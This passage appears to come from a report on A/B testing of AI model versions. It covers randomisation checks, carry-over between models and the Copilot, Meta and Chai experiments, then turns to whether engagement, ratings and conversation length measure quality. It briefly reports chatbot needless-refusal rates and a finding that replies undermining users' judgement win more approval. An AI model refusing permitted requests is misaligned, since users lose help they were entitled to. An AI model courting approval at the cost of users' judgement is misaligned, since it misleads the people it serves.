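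*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) reports that most root causes of a mismatch lie outside the experimentation platform, so finding them is laborious. Analysts check whether the mismatch began on a particular date and whether it affects one browser or all of them. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains that LinkedIn's software automatically compares the split among new users with the split among returning ones. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends counting users when the software allocates them, when their device activates the test and when they reach the feature under test. A mismatch that appears only at the last step may mean the new version has performance problems. Meta now uses an AI agent to help staff validate and diagnose results, but staff still decide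 whether to launch (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, 2026).

At Microsoft, a test must pass the mismatch check before anyone sees its results. The threshold is a p-value of 0.0005, which would produce about five false alarms in 10,000 sound tests. With 500 users per arm, one arm must lose about a fifth of its users to reach that threshold. With 50,000 per arm, a loss of about 2% is enough, and with 5 million, about 0.2%. So even this check is less sensitive in smaller tests, though *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale* adds that most real faults produce differences large enough to detect with few users.

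The check misses any fault that doesn't change the user counts. One example is the logging fault that hides return visits, since it loses visits rather than users. Another is a leak between the arms, where the treatment affects some control users but both arms still have the right number of people. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that none of its tests showed a mismatch. This is reassuring about lost users, but the tests could still have had faults of these kinds. Several of these faults are more likely, or more serious, when the product is an AI model.

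### What the old model leaves behind

When a chatbot test begins, many users have unfinished conversations, and some products also store memories of earlier ones. The current model wrote the replies in all these conversations, so the candidate, unlike the control, has to continue from another model's replies.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of switching models within a dialogue on two benchmarks. One model wrote every reply except the last, a second model wrote the last, and the result was compared with dialogues that the second model had written alone. The study covered all 72 ordered pairs of nine models, with 200 dialogues per benchmark. On the instruction-following benchmark, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The change was statistically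 significant for 18 of the 72 pairs, compared with about four expected by chance. The largest gain came when the small model GPT-5-nano took over from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The changes were smaller when a model continued from its own predecessor's replies, and an A/B test usually compares such a pair. GPT-5.2 did 4.5 points worse after GPT-5-mini's replies than after its own, and Gemini 3 Flash did 1 point better after those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither change was significant at the 5% level. The effect would probably be smaller still in a live test, because many conversations would be new and contain no replies from the other model. Still, 4.5 points is a lot when a company is looking for improvements of a fraction of a point.

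A company can avoid the problem by analysing only conversations that began after the test started and by giving each arm its own memory. Khraishi and colleagues also suggest logging which model wrote each reply, and replaying old conversations through a candidate before release. But a test without old histories estimates how the candidate performs for users who start afresh, while existing users will still have their histories when it is released.

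Users' habits also carry over from one model to the next. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, argues that people who have learned not to give a chatbot difficult tasks may keep avoiding them after getting a better model, so a short test misses the improvement. The argument is theoretical and includes no measurements from a live test. The obvious remedies are to run the test for longer or to tell users what the new model can do. Discarding data from the first days, a common way of letting users settle in, may not help. In Li's worked example, both models succeed on 90% of first requests. The better model's excellent drafts then encourage users to bring it harder tasks, and it succeeds on 72% of second requests, against 83% for the old model. Dropping the first round doubles the better model's apparent disadvantage, from 5.5 to 11 percentage points.

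Another kind of carry-over comes from earlier tests. If the software assigns users by their ID alone, users who were given a bad model in last month's treatment group may be placed together in this month's treatment group while still annoyed. Airbnb combines the user's ID with an ID for the experiment, which reshuffles users for each test, so both arms get about equal numbers of annoyed users. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports that an analysis of back-to-back experiments found no carry-over.

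Companies can also measure carry-over directly. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) describes a two-period test with four groups of users. One group gets the old version twice, one gets the new version twice, and the other two switch in opposite directions. In the second period, the group that switched to the old version and the group that had it all along are using the same product, so any difference between them beyond chance is carry-over.

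### Arms that share data or computers

In Jeunen's simulation, recommendation methods that learned from pooled data benefited from one another's discoveries. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, looked for the same effect in a real system with millions of users. The test had assigned whole countries to an algorithm that recommended more recently published content. Engagement with recent content rose more in control countries whose users had similar tastes to those in treated countries than in other control countries. Apparently the algorithm had learned from treated users which new items were good and also showed those items to control users. This would make the measured effect on recent content too small. The researchers acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous evidence.

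The most direct remedy for data sharing between the arms is to train each arm's model only on data from that arm. But both models then have less data than they would after a release, and the shortfall is greater in the smaller arm. Making the arms equal in size and leaving all other users out of the comparison removes this imbalance. Randomising whole countries or other clusters of similar users avoids leaving the models short of data but widens the confidence interval. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that fully isolating the arms is often infeasible. For a chatbot, freezing both models until the test is over is usually enough.

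Shared computing capacity can cause a similar problem. If both arms use the same servers and the candidate writes longer answers, it also delays the control arm's answers at busy times, so the comparison understates the delay the candidate causes. This is inferred from how queues behave, not measured, and the size of the effect will depend on how close the servers are to their limit. A company can instead give each arm its own servers in proportion to its traffic, or run a switchback experiment, which puts all users on one version for a few hours and then all of them on the other.

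Switchbacks have their own problem, because the effects of one period can carry over into the next. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops a test of whether these effects last longer than the analyst has assumed. Brennan and colleagues also object that switchbacks expose a large share of users to an untried version, if only briefly. Switchbacks seem a poor fit for a chatbot with memory, since every switch would give one model access to the other's conversations.

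### Faster or better?

Two models almost never answer at the same speed, and people use a slow product less. In an A/B test, a model that is only faster may therefore appear to give better answers.

GitHub's Copilot team measured something close to the effect of speed alone. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. To speed up each suggestion, the software guesses how it will begin, so the model can check several words at once instead of writing them one by one. The team ran the same model with good guesses and with poorer ones. With the poorer guesses, suggestions took 11.4% longer to appear, users accepted 7.9% fewer of them, and the share of users who accepted suggestions on at least two days fell by 3.1%. If the two groups had used different models, the team could easily have attributed these drops to worse suggestions. However, the average recorded output was also 12.7% shorter with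 the poorer guesses, so speed may not have been the only difference.

A second Copilot test removed a fixed delay of 200 milliseconds before stored suggestions appeared. Suggestions came 8.9% sooner on average, but acceptances didn't change significantly. The confidence interval ran from a fall of about 17% to a rise of 7%, so the effect could still be as large as the one in the first test.

For a release decision, the combined effect may be all that matters, since users get the model and its speed together. A company that wants to know whether the answers are better can add a third arm, in which it delays the faster model's replies to match the slower model's response times. Comparing the slower model with the delayed one then shows the effect of the answers, and comparing the delayed and undelayed arms shows the effect of speed. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026)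 describes an alternative without added delays, in which the company runs both models on the same live requests, shows users only the current model's replies, and compares the two sets of replies afterwards. This removes speed from the comparison, but the company can't see how users react to the candidate model.

### Models that change during the test

According to Khraishi and colleagues, the model behind a live conversation can change midway because of an upgrade, a switch to another provider or a fallback when the first model is unavailable. If the change affects both arms equally, the comparison remains fair, but the result is an average over two different products. If it affects only one arm, the "treatment" or "control" label refers to a different product from that point on.

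Fallbacks are harder to notice because they don't change the number of users in each arm, so the mismatch check misses them. If a tenth of the candidate's requests go to the current model because the candidate is overloaded, the arms become more alike and the measured effect shrinks by roughly a tenth. Teams can address this by fixing the exact model version for the duration of the test and logging which model produced each reply. Analysts can then measure the fallback rate, or analyse the days before and after an upgrade separately.

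### Who runs these checks?

Large web companies were already checking assignment and logging in 2019, so Welty and colleagues were wrong about them when they complained that year that people evaluate little besides scale. LinkedIn had automated its diagnosis of sample ratio mismatches by 2018, and Fabijan and colleagues published their catalogue of causes in 2019. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* credits the mismatch check to a 2009 paper.

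The claim fits other companies better. No one published a correction for Upworthy's caching fault for about ten years. The *Frequently Asked Questions* state that most testing platforms don't alert their users to mismatches. That page is undated, and the situation has improved at least in part, since Optimizely, a commercial platform, now checks the split automatically and continuously with a sequential test. A company that writes its own code to divide traffic between two models gets no such warning unless it builds one. If it has only a few hundred users per arm, the warning will catch only large faults.

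No equally simple check detects the faults specific to AI models, because these faults can occur without changing the number of users in an arm. Precautions against them consist mostly of keeping good records. Chou and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, agree that companies should record the circumstances of each test, and list the model version among the details that can matter later. They disagree among themselves about how much of this record-keeping a company should require.

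## What do published A/B tests of AI versions report?

Outsiders often learn about a company's A/B tests from a few percentages in an announcement. GitHub's *The road to better completions* credits an earlier Copilot model with 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Readers can't tell from these two figures how many other candidates the company tried, how uncertain the gains are, or what else changed along with the model. Two papers from 2026 disclose far more: Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (November) and Nie and colleagues' paper on Meta's character chatbot (March).

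### Replacing Copilot's three models

While a programmer types, Copilot can complete the code at the cursor, or propose changes to nearby lines or to lines farther away. A separate model used to handle each of these three tasks. To replace all three, Microsoft's team first merged the two editing models into one, which worked alongside the old completion model, and then trained the merged model to complete code as well.

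For each A/B test, the team drew a new random sample of users of the editor Visual Studio Code and split it equally between the versions. The tests ran for 5 to 14 days, most for at least a week. The team named its target metrics before each test and reported the same twelve metrics every time. Four of them count the suggestions each user saw, accepted, dismissed or ignored. Others cover delays, the amount of text in the model's input and output, and the share of users who accept suggestions on two or more days.

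The remaining two metrics measure accepted and retained characters. An acceptance count includes suggestions that the programmer deletes a moment later, so the team counts the characters that each user accepted and had not reverted after 30 seconds, and counts again after 5 minutes. If someone accepts 120 characters, deletes 50 of them at once and another 20 a few minutes later, the first total rises by 70 and the second by 50. The team caps each user's total at 35,000 characters. Both metrics measure volume, so a model that writes longer suggestions can score higher even if programmers keep the same fraction of what they accept.

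In the first step, the team mainly wanted a faster and cheaper system that was no worse for programmers. The speed gains are clear. Suggestions appeared 6.77% sooner, give or take 1.98 points, and the new model wrote 58.93% less text per response than the old editing models. No measure of behaviour got significantly worse, but the test was too small for this to be very reassuring. Accepted suggestions changed by −2.63% ± 9.35 and dismissed suggestions by +16.00% ± 19.10 (95% confidence intervals), so the data are compatible with dismissals rising by a third. The widths of these intervals imply that the test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 13% in acceptances or 27% in dismissals.

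The team acknowledges that a non-significant difference doesn't show that two versions are equally good. Its stated policy is to delay a release when the results are too uncertain to rule out harm. It still released this version, presumably because of the speed gains and internal testing.

### One model with two opposite results

In the second step, the team first removed the completion model and used the merged editing model in its place. Accepted suggestions fell by 22.45% and characters retained at 30 seconds by 18.99%. The team then trained the merged model on completions and tested ten candidates. It ran two A/B tests of the final one, both against the system it was meant to replace.

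The first test changed only the model. The second also changed the client, the part of the editor that decides when to ask the model for a suggestion and how to display it. The client changed in four ways: it predicted the start of each response more accurately, showed suggestions piece by piece as they arrived, chose the display format based on what the suggestion would change, and stopped repeating suggestions the programmer had ignored.

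| Metric | New model alone | New model with client changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | +2.92% ± 7.50 | +4.43% ± 7.41 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.24% ± 12.20 | −10.06% ± 9.85 |
| Ignored suggestions | +9.31% ± 6.91 | +5.64% ± 6.05 |
| Characters retained at 30 seconds | −13.27% ± 7.45 | −3.25% ± 5.67 |
| Characters retained at 5 minutes | −11.56% ± 7.83 | −2.42% ± 6.00 |
| Users accepting on two or more days | +2.04% ± 3.96 | +2.93% ± 2.50 |
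| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.82% ± 1.59 | −11.00% ± 1.12 |

Without the client changes, the model seemed to annoy programmers and leave them with less usable code. When the same model was tested with the changes, dismissals fell and the loss of retained characters was no longer significant.

Neither result for dismissals is secure. The team did not correct for multiple tests when it chose a version. It reports that the fall in dismissals (p = 0.045) is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for twelve metrics, which lowers the threshold to about 0.004. The 12.24% rise with the model alone (p = 0.049) also misses that threshold. The model's effect on retained characters meets it, with p-values of 0.0005 and 0.0038. So the best-supported behavioural finding in the table is that programmers kept less code with the new model when it came without the client changes.

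Another comparison explains the dismissals better. Under the older client behaviour, a programmer could ignore a completion, move the cursor, and then see the same suggestion again as a proposed edit. To test a rule that prevents this, the team gave both arms the new model and the other three client changes, so that they differed only in the rule. The rule cut dismissals by 22.40% ± 8.87, which remains clearly significant after correction, while acceptances and retained characters did not change significantly.

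This test had the same treatment arm and dates as the test in the right-hand column of the table, so the three groups can be compared directly. For every 100 suggestions that users of the old system dismissed, users of the new model with all four client changes dismissed about 90, and users of the new model without the rule against repeats dismissed about 116. The apparent improvement therefore depended on that one rule in the editor. The recovery in retained characters is harder to explain, because none of the four client changes significantly affected retained characters in separate tests. The recovery may come from several small effects or partly from chance.

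An A/B test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between its arms, which here included both the model and the software around it. If Microsoft had published only the second test, many readers would have taken it as evidence that the new model made better suggestions, a reading the team itself warns against. Testing the combined system is the right way to decide what to release, because programmers always use the model through an editor. But the result provides little evidence about how the model would perform in another editor, or whether the next model will need the same client changes.

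### What the internal testers found

The first step had four rounds of testing. In the second, two candidate models met all the quantitative criteria, both offline and in the A/B tests. But Microsoft staff who tried them found that they made suggestions too often, duplicated code, and inserted lines in the wrong place. For example, if a programmer was adding a password field after the email field throughout a file, the model would write the right line but put it before the email field or one field too late.

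The team writes that neither its offline benchmarks nor its online experiments captured these insertion errors. It doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is the width of the intervals. If misplaced lines spoil one suggestion in fifty, and every programmer who sees one rejects it, acceptances fall by about 2%. A test that can reliably detect only changes of 13% or more will usually miss that. Some programmers may also accept the suggestion and move the line themselves, which the metrics could count as at least a partial success.

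In response, the team collected 19 cases of known serious failures and checked every later candidate against them. The final model passed 18. In the remaining case it still duplicated code, as did every other second-step candidate the team checked. The team accepted this in return for better completions.

During an internal test of the final model, the team also surveyed about 200 of the most active users, all of whom had the new version, and got 25 replies. Three people thought the suggestions had improved compared with earlier weeks, 22 noticed no difference, and nobody thought they had got worse. The respondents knew they were in an experiment and were comparing the new version with their memory of the old one. No control group answered the same questions. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the true share of users who thought the suggestions had got worse could be as high as 11%.

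The written comments were perhaps more useful than the counts. Of the sixteen people who left one, six complained about how suggestions behaved in the editor, for example that they intercepted the Tab or Enter key, appeared in the middle of typing, or did not go away. These complaints are about the client, which fits the evidence from the A/B tests that the client matters as much as the model.

### Choosing among 24 candidates

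Across the two steps, the team put 24 candidates into A/B tests and released two. It stopped four tests early, in most cases because interim results showed clear harm. The other 20 tests produced 240 comparisons on the twelve metrics. If no candidate had changed anything, about 12 comparisons would have been significant at the 5% level by chance.

The team used the same tests to select the two released versions and to estimate their effects, and it notes that this can inflate the published estimates. In the first step, the reduction in waiting time was almost seven standard errors from zero, so selection can't have exaggerated it much. The 10.06% fall in dismissals was only two standard errors from zero, so selection probably exaggerated it, a problem known as the winner's curse.

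Because the team named its targets in advance, readers can distinguish the speed gains it predicted from other metrics that happened to move. This helps less with the fall in dismissals, which Microsoft reports prominently in its summary. The team specifically predicted fewer dismissals in the test of the rule against repeats, while the stated goal of the second step was to replace the old system without making the guardrail metrics worse.

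### Eight versions of Meta's chatbot

In Meta's tests, by contrast, Nie and colleagues wanted each new model to make people use the chatbot more. They judged success by breadth (on how many days people used it) and depth (how much active users did). Neither measure included a penalty for time badly spent. They don't define depth exactly, but they mention total sends in an appendix, which suggests that it is a count of messages.

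The following results compare each of the eight versions after the public launch with the model then in production. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Release | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.38% (−1.70 to 0.95) | 3.52% (−0.77 to 7.99) |
| 9 | September 2024 | 1.73% (0.71 to 2.76) | 1.38% (−3.03 to 6.00) |
| 10 | September 2024 | 2.09% (0.94 to 3.25) | 3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) |
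| 11 | October 2024 | 4.47% (3.47 to 5.48) | 18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) |
| 12 | November 2024 | 0.05% (−0.40 to 0.48) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| 13 | January 2025 | 2.12% (1.56 to 2.68) | 19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14 | February 2025 | 8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) |
| 15 | March 2025 | 0.41% (−0.12 to 0.94) | 5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) |

The paper's headline claim is that seven of the eight versions raised both metrics, but its own figures show six, because breadth fell slightly for version 8. Only four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had significant gains on both. That is still a strong record, and several of the lifts are so many standard errors from zero that they would remain significant after any correction for multiple tests. Meta also published its failures, which makes the series more believable than successes alone would be. But the paper doesn't report how many other candidates Meta tested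 and never released.

It also leaves out the number of users. The intervals suggest that this number varied a great deal. Version 14 had the largest breadth lift in the series, but also the least precise, with an interval more than five times as wide as version 12's. If users' behaviour was about equally variable in the two tests, the test of version 14 had about a thirtieth as many users as the test of version 12.

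Nie and colleagues plot a steady rise in total engagement over the period and say that model updates don't account for all of it. Multiplying the eight lifts together would give a gain of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. This calculation assumes that each effect lasted beyond its test week and was as large for later users as for those in the test. Microsoft's team declined to make this kind of calculation for Copilot, which had only two steps to combine.

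As with Copilot, the versions differed in more than the quality of their writing, so the gains in the table can't all be credited to better conversation. Version 9 could draw pictures on request. Nie and colleagues report that this feature raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, which is nearly all of version 9's lift. Version 10 could also send pictures unasked, which they describe as the main cause of its gain.

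Some of Meta's other tests changed only one part of the training, which shows more clearly what caused a difference. In one, the team trained the same starting model either on recent conversations with the current chatbot or on conversations with earlier versions. Training on recent conversations gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Another test compared two training algorithms and found a 1.52% difference in breadth. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these comparisons.

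### What Meta monitored besides engagement

The team tracked many properties of the chatbot's replies, including needless refusals, length, lists, emoji, preachy or positive tone, repeated stock phrases, and failures to stay in character. It also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. By version 8, the rate at which the chatbot broke its character's instructions had fallen from 26.6% to 5.8%.

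The team produced these figures outside the A/B tests, by giving each version a fixed set of prompts and having simple rules or another language model grade the replies. The figures can show that a version has become preachier, but not how using it affected people. The only A/B test outcomes the paper reports are breadth and depth, so readers can't tell whether, for example, complaints or blocked messages rose along with engagement.

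The paper's main text and appendix also differ on other measures. The text reports that needless refusals on users' prompts fell from over 20% to under 5%, but the appendix gives a fall from 48.8% to 20.4%. The text describes a surge of emoji in versions 11 and 12, but in the appendix those versions use fewer emoji than version 1. The paper doesn't discuss either discrepancy, though different sets of prompts might explain both.

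The team watched one measure most closely, the win rate of each new version according to a reward model, which Meta had trained separately to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Version 12's win rate over its predecessor was 70.7% on prompts from users but 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. The team took this as a sign that overfitting had caused version 12's poor A/B test result, and decided to keep win rates below 65%. It writes that later versions stayed within the limit, but the appendix lists a win rate of 68.1% on users' prompts for version 14, which had the largest breadth lift of any version. Version 14's win rate on internal prompts was 57.3%, so the gap between the two win rates may be a better warning sign than the limit, but a single failure is weak evidence for a rule.

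### Earlier tests at Chai

Chai Research was already using A/B tests to compare chatbots on engagement by 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests on the company's app, which offers conversations with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and a small reward model chose which one to send. Users in the control arm got the chatbot without this selection.

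Chai tested versions in two stages. It first measured average conversation length over about twelve hours. It then tested the versions that beat the previous best on at least 10,000 new users per arm, and measured how many were still using the app after 30 days. The abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer, and that this "translates to" an increase in retention of more than 30%. The largest increase in length in the detailed results is 54.33%, and the published paper still has "X%" placeholders where numbers should be.

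The detailed results also contradict the idea that longer conversations produced the better retention. Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models over 30 days. The first favoured replies that would keep the conversation going, and made conversations 23.6% longer and retention 12.1% higher. The second favoured replies that users would not ask the chatbot to redo, and made conversations only 3.6% longer but retention 24.7% higher. The third combined the two aims, and made conversations 16.8% longer and retention 30.3% higher. The version with the longest conversations therefore had the smallest gain in retention, which was Chai's main criterion. Chai would have picked that version if it had stopped after the twelve-hour stage.

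Chai also tested the effect of speed by deliberately slowing the chatbot down. One extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3.01%, and two extra seconds shortened them by 6.10%.

A year later, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported another 30-day test on the same app. A chatbot that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply had higher engagement and retention than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The paper gives the group size as at least 10,000 users in the text but 5,000 in a figure caption, and its summary table has no confidence intervals.

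The reports have become more detailed since then, but neither of the 2026 papers gives user numbers for its arms, whereas Chai gave at least a minimum.

| | *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* | Nie and colleagues | Irvine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Equal random split of a small fraction of users; candidate against the production system | Usually 10% of traffic per arm; new version against the production model | Random groups with and without a reward model; at least 10,000 new users per arm in retention tests |
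| Duration | 5 to 14 days | 7 days | About 12 hours for conversation length; 30 days for retention |
| Metrics | Twelve, covering suggestions, retained characters, repeat use, speed and text volume | Engagement breadth and depth | Conversation length, requests for a new reply, retention |
| Limits that the authors state | No correction for multiple tests; selection may inflate effects; no measure of the two steps' combined effect | Low power before launch; model updates explain only part of the growth in engagement | Users and conditions change over time, so only comparisons within a test are fair |

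## What do clicks, ratings and return visits measure?

Meta, Microsoft and Chai took days of use, retained code and conversation length as signs of a better product, but usage can also rise when a product gets worse. Kohavi and colleagues' 2012 paper *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (not the 2020 textbook of the same title) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users in one arm very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more ads, which looked good next to the results.

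The increases were real, and a larger sample would only have confirmed them. Bing's managers also cared about both quantities, since their goals included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. To find a better metric, the paper splits the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a run of activity that ends after 30 minutes without any. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users, so total queries depend on sessions per user and queries per session. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling, and fewer may mean that they have given up. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion because satisfied users come back more often. In an invented example, a bug cuts sessions per user from 10 to 9.5 a month and raises queries per session from 2 to 2.35. Total queries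 rise by nearly 12%, although people are coming back less.

### What makes a measure valid?

Psychologists had faced this problem with personality and intelligence tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out how to judge whether a score reflects its construct, in their case a supposed attribute of a person. In their main example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires interpreting the scores, which might instead reflect something else, such as academic ambition. Ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if the scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims.

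Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. Observations support an interpretation to the extent that they fit the whole network, so validity comes in degrees. When two supposed measures of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either measure or in the construct itself.

By this standard, saying that Meta's version 11 raised days of use by 4.47% involves no interpretation. Saying that version 11 is a better chatbot is an interpretation and needs further evidence. One test is whether a metric of quality falls when the product is made worse. Conversation length passed this test when Chai slowed its chatbot down and conversations got shorter, but queries and revenue failed it because they did not fall when Bing's results got worse.

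In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick treats validity as a property of what a score means and the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. A measure can leave out part of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. It can also respond to something else, which is called construct-irrelevant variance, as when students score badly on a history exam because they read slowly. Measuring a chatbot's usefulness by days of use could have both problems, since the count leaves out whether the answers were right and may rise because the app sends reminders. Messick applies the same principles to scores that describe institutions or objects, such as a school's dropout rate, which matters here because an A/B test scores versions of a system, not the people who use them.

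Messick also counts the social consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, reject this view. They call a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, also defend keeping politics and science apart. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, attributes part of the dispute to the fact that Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of instruments, while Messick treats it as a property of inferences.

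The causal definition usefully requires that benefit to users raise an A/B metric, but this is not enough to make the metric a good measure of benefit. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) points out that if intelligence slightly raises income, and income pays for holidays, a survey of holiday travel would count as a valid intelligence test. The Hamilton scale for depression, which has 17 questions, some of them about sleep, may be good enough to compare rates of depression in two regions. But in a drug trial, which is closer to product testing, a sleeping pill could improve the score without treating anyone's depression.

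The same can happen with return visits. Among users of a single version, those who find the chatbot more useful may well come back more often. A company could confirm this correlation and conclude that return visits measure usefulness. But a new version can raise return visits in some way other than being more useful, as the sleeping pill does with the depression score. A/B tests are especially prone to this problem because they compare the effects of interventions, and developers can change almost anything.

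### Applying the theory to software

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to computational systems. One of their examples is American software that selects patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predicted the cost of care instead. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with comparable needs. Outside researchers analysed one model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Costs can be measured very precisely from accounting data, but that did not make cost a good measure of need.

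Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability over time from seven aspects of validity. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to a chatbot company that treats days of use as a measure of usefulness.

| Aspect | Question | What one would check for days of use |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the measure stay the same while the construct does? | Repeated tests of the same two versions give similar lifts |
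| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Obviously worse versions do not win |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It leaves out whether answers are correct |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be valid? | Winning versions also do better when experts inspect users' finished work |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other constructs? | Reminders alone do not raise it |
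| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes that it doesn't include? | Users with more days of use finish more of their tasks |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? | Models that make more errors score lower |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Teams do not start building a chatbot that is hard to put down |

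Few fields would do well on this list. Welty and colleagues referred AI researchers to psychometrics for guidance on validity, but Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, writes that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. AI benchmarks have a similar problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when statistical methods extract a model's underlying "capabilities" from its scores on many tests, the main capability is often a stand-in for the model's size.

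### Which construct does the decision need?

"Better" can mean several things, and a company may need different meanings for different decisions. Usefulness is how far the product helps people do what they set out to do. Satisfaction is how they feel about it. Productivity is how much work of a given quality they complete in an hour. Commercial value is the revenue they will bring in over time, minus the cost of serving them. Chou and colleagues report that experimenters increasingly have to weigh user value against business value, engagement, retention and computing costs.

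A metric can be valid for one of these constructs and invalid for another. In the Bing test, revenue per user accurately measured the month's income, but it was a poor predictor of future income and a very misleading measure of usefulness. Days of use may track commercial value in an app funded by advertising. In an app with a flat monthly fee, an extra day of use adds to the company's computing costs and earns nothing unless it makes the user more likely to renew.

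Randomisation rules out rival explanations that affect both arms alike, such as a competitor's outage. A difference between the arms could still come from anything the new version changes, such as the tone, length or speed of its replies, or the number of reminders it sends.

### Thumbs up or down

Very few users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although these ratings seem to be the most direct evidence of satisfaction. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google. The developers had about 6,300 conversations with about 36,000 turns, and rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%. The sample included only people who had made more than ten requests, so they were not typical users.

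At that rate, 40,000 users who each send ten messages a week would leave about 2,400 ratings a week. If the ratings are independent and 70% are positive, a test with two arms of this size could reliably detect a difference of about 4 percentage points, but not one of 1 point.

Two versions that satisfy users equally can also get different scores, because users choose which replies to rate. Suppose each version writes 100,000 replies and satisfies users with 80% of them. With the old version, users rate 0.5% of the replies they like and 1% of those they dislike, which gives 400 thumbs up and 200 down, or 67% positive. The new version ends each reply with a cheerful question, and users now rate 1% of the replies they like. This gives 800 thumbs up and 200 down, or 80% positive, although users are no more satisfied than before. Random assignment does not prevent this, because users decide whether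 to rate after they have seen the version.

Even if every user left a rating, the ratings would measure what people think of a reply, which can differ from how good it is. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be pleased with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with the potential to undermine users' judgement received more approval than average.

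Users can judge a chatbot differently depending on how they are asked. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed users about the chatbots they had just tried. The users' explicit ratings were much more lenient than their interview answers suggested, and the two measures correlated only weakly. This is poor convergent validity, but it doesn't show which measure is inaccurate, especially since software scored the interviews.

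### A choice between two replies

Some products occasionally show a user two replies to the same message and ask which is better. Since one person judges both, differences between strict and lenient raters largely cancel out. The answers come only from users who bother to choose, and only for the kinds of message where the product offers a choice.

A user may prefer a reply because it is longer, more neatly laid out, more confident or more flattering. Its position on the screen may also matter, although the company can cancel that effect by shuffling the order. A user who chooses within seconds can't take account of later results, such as what happens when they follow the advice. These choices therefore come closest to measuring immediate preference. They are a reasonable basis for deciding between writing styles but a weak one for deciding between sources of tax advice.

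### Conversation length

Conversation length covers everyone who chats, so a company doesn't have to rely on volunteers, but its meaning is much less clear. The practitioners at the 2026 roundtable behind Chou and colleagues' paper said that longer sessions with a coding assistant, for example, could reflect delight or frustration. They listed the need for metrics that distinguish the two among their main challenges.

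Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of developers' messages in Google's logs. Conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns on average, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. A company that treated long conversations as successes would therefore often be counting failures. Short conversations aren't a reliable sign of success either, because a short neutral one might end with a solved problem or with a developer who gave up.

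Some conversations may have counted as negative because they were long, which would make part of the gap an artefact. A long conversation gives users more chances to send an irritated message, and irritated messages were about seven times as common as appreciative ones. The sentiment labels also matched the human verdict in only 75% of the messages checked.

A new version can lengthen conversations without pleasing or annoying anyone, by asking a question at the end of each reply. Users of an app for talking with fictional characters may want longer conversations, but in a coding assistant they could waste users' time.

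### Return visits

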